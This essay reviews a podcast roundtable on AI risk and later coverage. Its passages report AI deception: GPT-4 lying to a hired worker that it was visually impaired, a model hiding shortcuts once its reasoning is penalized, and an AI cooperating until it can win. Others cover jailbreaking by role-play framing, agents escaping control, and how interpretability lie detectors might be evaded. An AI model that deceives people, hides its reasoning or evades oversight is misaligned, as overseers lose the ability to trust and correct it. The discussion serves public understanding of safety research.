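Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many prime numbers lie below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a very tight limit on how far the true count can stray from that estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had discovered "working with Claude", the company's model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He had written it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

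Two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Aaronson got his wish in just over three years, but the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code and came without a paper to explain them. Hughes had asked about a machine that cares for people, and even a great proof doesn't show whether the machine that found it cares for them.

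### Do users' ratings align a model?

Hughes asked whether ChatGPT became more aligned each time it collected users' opinions of its answers and changed as a result. Aaronson said that OpenAI did feed those opinions back into the model. The larger step toward alignment had come earlier, when OpenAI used contractors' ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the standard form of this training, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers use their choices to train a second model that gives each answer a score *r*. The engineers fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), which means that an answer with a much higher score should win nearly every time. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. The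 score represents what raters approve of, judging only from what they can see.

Marcus had called GPT-4 amoral. Aaronson thought this training gave it at least "a semblance of morality", but considered it an open question how far that would carry over to unfamiliar situations. Marcus and Yudkowsky both thought the effect was superficial, for different reasons. Marcus pointed to jailbreaking, in which users get around a model's restrictions by rephrasing a request. A model might refuse to give dangerous instructions and then supply them for a character in a play, which suggested to him that it had never understood the reason for the rule.

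Yudkowsky expected companies to fix that. He said that what makes a person press thumbs up is a question of fact, and that a smart enough system will learn the answer without necessarily caring about it. "The AI that kills everyone will know the difference," he told Marcus. He wanted to know whether rewarding a system for doing what its operators want also gives it a reason to do so when they can't see what it is doing.

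Suppose engineers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model might stop taking shortcuts, or it might keep taking them without mentioning them. Its score would improve either way, and someone who saw only the written reasoning could not tell which had happened.

Mythos 5's answers about harming real people raise the same doubt. The model could evidently tell what its operators would disapprove of. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to check this. Aaronson's question is therefore still open, and rather more is at stake now than when he raised it.

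### A day at work, and an alarm

Hughes asked Aaronson what an AI safety researcher did on a typical day. By comparison, he could picture a worried climate scientist modeling how far emissions have to fall.

Aaronson started with his work on watermarking. A language model normally picks each word partly by chance from several plausible ones. A watermark puts a secret pattern into those choices, which a reader won't notice but someone with the key can detect in a long enough text. He said he and his colleagues had made major advances in the past year, although a determined person could still remove it.

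Other researchers work on interpretability, which means looking inside a network to see what it is doing. Aaronson described work by Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley on models trained to say false things, such as that two plus two is five. The researchers could find an internal layer where the model still represented the truth before a later layer overrode it, which gave them a kind of lie detector.

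The Alignment Research Center, which Aaronson's former student Paul Christiano ran, tested models for dangerous abilities before release. Its staff had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself, make money or deceive people. GPT-4 could not copy itself, but it worked out how to hire a person online to solve a test meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be visually impaired.

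Yudkowsky predicted that a good enough lie detector would catch an AI planning to kill people, unless the AI was smart enough to route its thoughts around the detector. "Now what?" he asked. Aaronson said everyone would then have a warning bell, and wanted people to agree beforehand on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. Yudkowsky doubted that the world could stop. He imagined people saying they still had to build AIs that sometimes lied to them, or China would get ahead. Aaronson thought a clear experiment would at least improve the odds, since what was obvious to Yudkowsky was not obvious to most people.

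Marcus shared the worry about China and repeated his call for researchers to look beyond language models. Yudkowsky's institute had done so, working on how to design an agent that changes its goal when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and builds the same button into any copy of itself. He said the problem was still unsolved after years of work.

### How Hughes moderated

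Hughes followed up best when an answer was vague or missed his point. Yudkowsky brought up his treaty only because Hughes asked what "back off" meant. Hughes restated his question about a caring superintelligence twice. He also asked "Is that a joke?" when Yudkowsky suggested that OpenAI should run the 2024 election.

For long stretches the guests ran the discussion. After the exchange about the op-ed they went on to driverless cars, invented references and false proofs about prime numbers, until Yudkowsky ended it by saying that this line of argument had no natural endpoint. Marcus, not Hughes, asked Yudkowsky whether annihilation was a certainty. Aaronson questioned Marcus about the Senate hearing, and Hughes stayed out of the argument over whether an older AI would help people against a newer one.

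When Yudkowsky said that a dangerous AI would cooperate until it could win, Hughes didn't ask the natural and important follow-up question of how anyone could tell such an AI from a safe one. Marcus spoke next and changed the subject. Aaronson's lie detector was the closest anyone came to an answer, and it came up only because Hughes had asked about a researcher's working day.

Hughes ended by asking for ten seconds of advice for a talented 18-year-old who wanted to work on the problem. Marcus recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and might let people write values into a system directly. Aaronson said to learn computer science and mathematics, then "wow everyone with a new idea". Yudkowsky said to find the flaws in your own arguments before they show up in practice, and Marcus said he agreed with all of it.

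## How did listeners judge the episode, and what else has Hughes said about AI?

Most of the readers of Aaronson's blog who judged the episode as a whole liked it, though some thought it was repetitive or didn't challenge Yudkowsky's central claim enough. Hughes has returned to AI on his podcast several times since December 2025, usually to ask a guest about jobs, trust, investment or war. He says much less about his own views. In the sources consulted, which exclude his columns and his appearances on other people's shows, he gives no probability that AI will kill everyone and supports no particular AI policy.

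### The guests' verdicts

Aaronson thought the conversation went well because the alliances kept changing, and even Yudkowsky and Marcus occasionally sided against him. With mock gratitude, he also quoted an X user who had skipped every part where Aaronson spoke and found the rest "almost bearable to watch".

Marcus said on air that he and Aaronson always seemed to disagree by email, but that he completely agreed with Aaronson's closing summary, which called for more research and refused to treat doom as either obvious or absurd. Aaronson joked that their email disagreements were a selection effect, since they write to each other about the things they disagree on. Yudkowsky did not share in the agreement and said that after two decades he had a sense of the road map, and that the field was so far behind on it that it needed to back off.

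Neither Marcus nor Yudkowsky commented under Aaronson's post. The sources consulted contain no later response from either of them, no forum discussion and no press review. A few pages linked to the post, including a Nautilus magazine article on superintelligence that cited it for Aaronson's work on watermarks, and a blog post on AI control and monetary policy that cited a remark about how hard it is to spot GPT-4's flaws.

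### What Aaronson's readers thought

Of the post's 92 comments, 74 are from readers, 14 are from Aaronson, and four are automatic notices of links from other sites. Many of the readers' comments are not about the episode. From around comment 60 on, readers mostly discussed whether models can learn from data generated by other models, and a paper with a claimed proof that human-level AI is computationally out of reach.

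Followers of a theoretical computer scientist's blog are not a representative audience, and many came because they already liked one of the guests. Several also said they preferred reading to listening. Halfway through, one of them, Qwerty, praised the "non-alarmist discussion" and called Hughes "such a calm coherent thinker". But Aaronson's edited transcript leaves out many of Hughes's interruptions and false starts, so some of that calm may come from the editing.

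One reader, Ilio, called the episode one of the best conversations ever on the topic. Another, starspawn0, admired its civility and contrasted it with a Twitter quarrel soon afterwards between Marcus and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher. Howard had reported that GPT-4 correctly answered the first three examples he tried from a paper claiming it could not reason. Marcus called Howard's post "a perfect encapsulation of what is wrong with the culture of AI today". When Howard objected, Marcus apologized and said he had meant to attack a common habit on Twitter, not Howard. Howard then called him a bully. Aaronson sided with Howard, though he thought Twitter might be partly to blame. The contrast suggests that Hughes's format helped, because Marcus disagreed with the other two guests for an hour and a half on the episode without a similar quarrel.

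JimV gave up about halfway through the transcript. He thought podcasts were a poor way to work through complicated issues, even with experts, and complained that the talk "seemed to go on and on over the same ground". The complaint is partly fair, since the guests returned at least four times to whether people would get more than one try. Sometimes they added something, such as Hughes's example of a series of frauds, but at other times they mostly restated the disagreement.

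After reading the discussion a couple of times, Shmi concluded that the guests really disagreed about what warning, or "fire alarm," should stop research and whether it had already come. In Shmi's reading, Yudkowsky thought GPT-4 was warning enough, Marcus thought GPT-4 was not even heading toward AGI, and Aaronson thought cautious research could continue because danger was still far away. Shmi regretted that the guests turned to politics just as they reached this question.

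That describes Yudkowsky well but oversimplifies the other two. Marcus had proposed a place to stop, at least until people could control a deliberately malicious GPT-4. Aaronson had said only that he did not know how far away danger was, and he wanted people to agree on the alarms in advance. But Shmi is right that the conversation veered. Soon after Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do after an alarm, it turned to China, and nobody named a result that would make all three guests stop.

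Other readers thought the guests had missed something. David Wecker was surprised that they said so little about the possibility that an AI's intelligence could grow geometrically. Yudkowsky had asked how fast things would "snowball" once an AI was better than humanity at building the next AI, but Aaronson moved on to GPT's memory and its invented references. Another reader, Andrew, objected that everyone seemed to assume a few big companies would keep control of AI. He wrote that if millions of slightly different systems existed, it might take only one bad one. A late commenter wanted more balance, with more from people who build these systems and work on alignment "in the trenches". Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI, but he had said during the episode that he was a relative newcomer.

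Two readers doubted that an AI could keep its intentions secret. Antoine Deleforge argued that people would always have an advantage over it, because they can read and change every number inside a model. That is true, but people can read all the numbers without understanding them, which was Yudkowsky's complaint. Bill Benzon pointed out that a language model kept nothing from one session to the next, and asked how it could develop the sense of itself that deception requires. This was a reasonable point about the ChatGPT of 2023, but it is weaker against the agents of 2026, which can keep notes on their own progress, as Mythos 5 did in the British incident.

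### The objection nobody answered

A reader called Uspring disputed Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence leads to goals. Yudkowsky had said that training tends to produce wants because wanting things is an effective way of getting them. Uspring thought this was circular, since a goal is by definition something you want. Uspring added that evolution giving people both wants and intelligence doesn't show that one causes the other, and wondered why neither Aaronson nor Marcus had challenged such a central claim.

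Yudkowsky's argument isn't quite circular, because he was claiming that systems with steady aims outperform systems without them, which could turn out to be false. Uspring also thought Yudkowsky was contradicting his own view that intelligence can go with almost any goal, but Yudkowsky can consistently hold that a very intelligent system will have some goals and that they could be nearly anything. The point about evolution is stronger. It shows that wanting and intelligence can develop together, but not that they have to.

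Marcus had partly challenged the idea earlier, when he complained about treating machines as if they wanted things. Hughes spoke right after Yudkowsky's explanation and brought up baldness. His question was good, but it moved the discussion from whether an AI would have goals to how suddenly it would become dangerous.

Aaronson never replied to Uspring directly. He came closest in answering JimV, who had insisted that programs do what their programmers tell them. Aaronson asked JimV to imagine a god who sets up deterministic laws of physics that eventually lead to someone writing a novel. The god asked for the novel only in the sense that programmers who trained a language model to predict the next word asked for everything it can do. This is a good argument that training can produce abilities nobody requested, but it leaves open whether training also produces wants.

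### What Aaronson did answer

When Marcus said that GPT did nothing all that reliably, Aaronson began his answer with "Okay, nevertheless". Nick Drozd asked how far anyone could wave the problem away like that. Aaronson replied that he had gone on to give reasons. He compared GPT's critics to someone who sees how slow and dangerous the Wright brothers' plane is and concludes that nothing like it will ever carry passengers across the Atlantic.

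Another reader, matt, asked why Yudkowsky got so much credit when science fiction had described dangerous AI for generations. Aaronson said that Yudkowsky's contribution was to insist that the danger was real and build a social movement around solving it. For decades, the movement's problem was that it sounded too much like science fiction.

Aaronson and ExPhysProf discussed how likely a superintelligence is to want to destroy humanity. ExPhysProf argued that humans can no more guess such a mind's aims than a chimpanzee can imagine an interest in quantum computing. He then said that destroying humanity was "measure zero" among its possible aims, a share so small that it counts as nothing. Aaronson asked how he could be so certain about aims he had said humans couldn't guess. Aaronson said he keeps asking Yudkowsky the opposite question, because Yudkowsky is just as confident that the share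 is close to one.

GullibleCynic defended Yudkowsky by arguing that far more possible goals lead to doom than to survival, so if nobody can choose an AI's goal, it will probably be a deadly one. Replying to a similar comment, Aaronson said this was not quite the right calculation. A neural network full of random numbers pursues no goals, so counting every possible network doesn't help. He wanted to know the probability that a system has deadly goals, given that it is intelligent enough to pursue any goals and that people made it intelligent by a method they know. That probability could be much higher or much lower than the share of deadly goals among all possible goals. For example, training on human writing might make humane goals more likely, while rewarding results might favor ruthless ones. Aaronson was skeptical of anyone on any side who claimed to know the answer.

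Adam Treat accused the heads of AI companies of using talk of doom to distract the public and protect their profits. Aaronson said that he had met a large fraction of the people in AI safety and was very confident Treat was wrong about their motives. Treat then quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said that competition was a more important reason than safety for keeping GPT-4's details secret. Sutskever's statement supports Treat about the secrecy, but it doesn't show that people at OpenAI were insincere about the danger. Both men had a stake in the argument, since Aaronson worked for OpenAI and Treat volunteered that he owned part of a company devoted to open models.

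### What Hughes has said for himself

Almost none of the comments address Hughes's own questions. One exception came from Danylo Yakymenko, who found Yudkowsky's position annoying. He called Hughes's question about a superintelligence that cares for people "very sensible" and thought pessimists neglected the possibility. He observed that Christians have long believed in a being far more powerful than they are, impossible to predict, and loving.

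Hughes's question doesn't mean that he hoped for such a machine. When Marcus objected that leaving an AI to work out its own desires, with no human in the loop, sounded like a really bad idea, Hughes said, "Oh, I agree." That is the nearest he came at the roundtable to a position on how people should build AI, and someone could agree with it and favor Yudkowsky's treaty, Marcus's agency or neither. Hughes endorsed none of the guests' proposals and gave no odds of his own for extinction, which he described as either highly likely or a remote risk, "depending on your view".

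Hughes's question-and-answer episode of 22 December 2025 is the most likely place to find his opinion on AI and jobs. He and his producer, Poppy Damon, spent 50 minutes on listeners' questions. In the episode description on Play Podcasts' *Conversations with Coleman* page, he lists "AI and the future of work" among his topics, along with Donald Trump, birth rates, psychedelics, social media and children, religion and meritocracy. The description leaves out his answers, so we can't tell from it whether he expects AI to take people's jobs.

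Two weeks earlier Hughes had said a little more. Introducing an interview with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, he wrote that they discussed how social media and AI "have accelerated our collective slide into suspicion". They also talked about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. Hughes may have been summarizing Hoffman's view in the claim about suspicion, but he stated it as fact. The claim also fits his 2023 remark that smartphones and social media had probably harmed teenage girls, since both concern harm that people already experience.

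### His later conversations about AI

Hughes did not turn the roundtable into a series. A week later he released a conversation about panpsychism, the theory that consciousness is a basic feature of the universe, and the week after that his debate on color blindness. No later description mentions AI in The Free Press' episode list, *Conversations With Coleman*, which runs to March 2025. Guests may still have brought it up, since some descriptions contain only links. The descriptions from August to November 2025 don't mention AI either, so the Hoffman interview seems to have begun a run of episodes that touch on it.

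In the February 2026 episode "Designer Babies and AI Jobs Are No Longer Sci-Fi", Hughes talked about gene editing, embryo selection and AI with Jamie Metzl, a former national security official who writes about the future of biotechnology. According to its description, the hardest questions ahead are probably moral rather than technical. If that applies to AI as well as to embryos, it differs greatly from the view Yudkowsky and Marcus shared at the roundtable, that nobody knew how to make a machine follow even a simple moral rule.

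AI was a smaller part of two conversations in March. The political theorist Yuval Levin discussed "the coming politics of AI" near the end of an hour on conservatism and the Constitution, and the economist Tyler Cowen briefly said whether he thought AI was a bubble. Sam Harris also discussed the biggest risks facing humanity with Hughes that month. The episode description mentions Iran and jihadists with nuclear weapons but not AI, which is odd because Harris had interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares about their book six months earlier. They may still have discussed AI. In April, Ashley Rindsberg argued that a small group of editors had biased Wikipedia's political articles, and he and Hughes discussed how those biases end up in AI systems.

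On 1 June, Hughes released "Why You Shouldn't Be Scared of AI", which sounds like a reply to the roundtable's title, "Will AI Destroy Us?", but was about money. His guest, the venture capitalist Aman Verjee, had written a history of financial bubbles, and the questions about AI in the episode's description in The Free Press' *Conversations with Coleman* are whether it is a bubble and how it will end. In a bubble, investors pay too much, which they can do even for a technology that works very well. No answer from Verjee would therefore have told listeners whether AI was safe, and by then agents had already begun to escape control inside OpenAI.

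Hughes returned to the subject of AI catastrophe on 24 August, with the writer Robert Wright. In his introduction to the episode, *This Is How AI Starts a Nuclear War*, Hughes (2026) writes that an argument in Wright's book *The God Test* "stuck with me". According to Hughes, Wright thinks that "AI isn't dangerous because it might spontaneously turn on us" but for another reason. Hughes doesn't say here that he accepts the argument, but this is the strongest interest he has shown in any particular account of the risk. The view Wright rejects is not exactly Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky expected an AI that turned on people to have had other goals all along.

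Judging by the title, Wright's fear is closer to Marcus's 2023 warning of an accidental nuclear war. Aaronson spoke next, about two kinds of mathematicians, and Hughes did not return to the subject then, but three years later he spent an hour and seven minutes on it.
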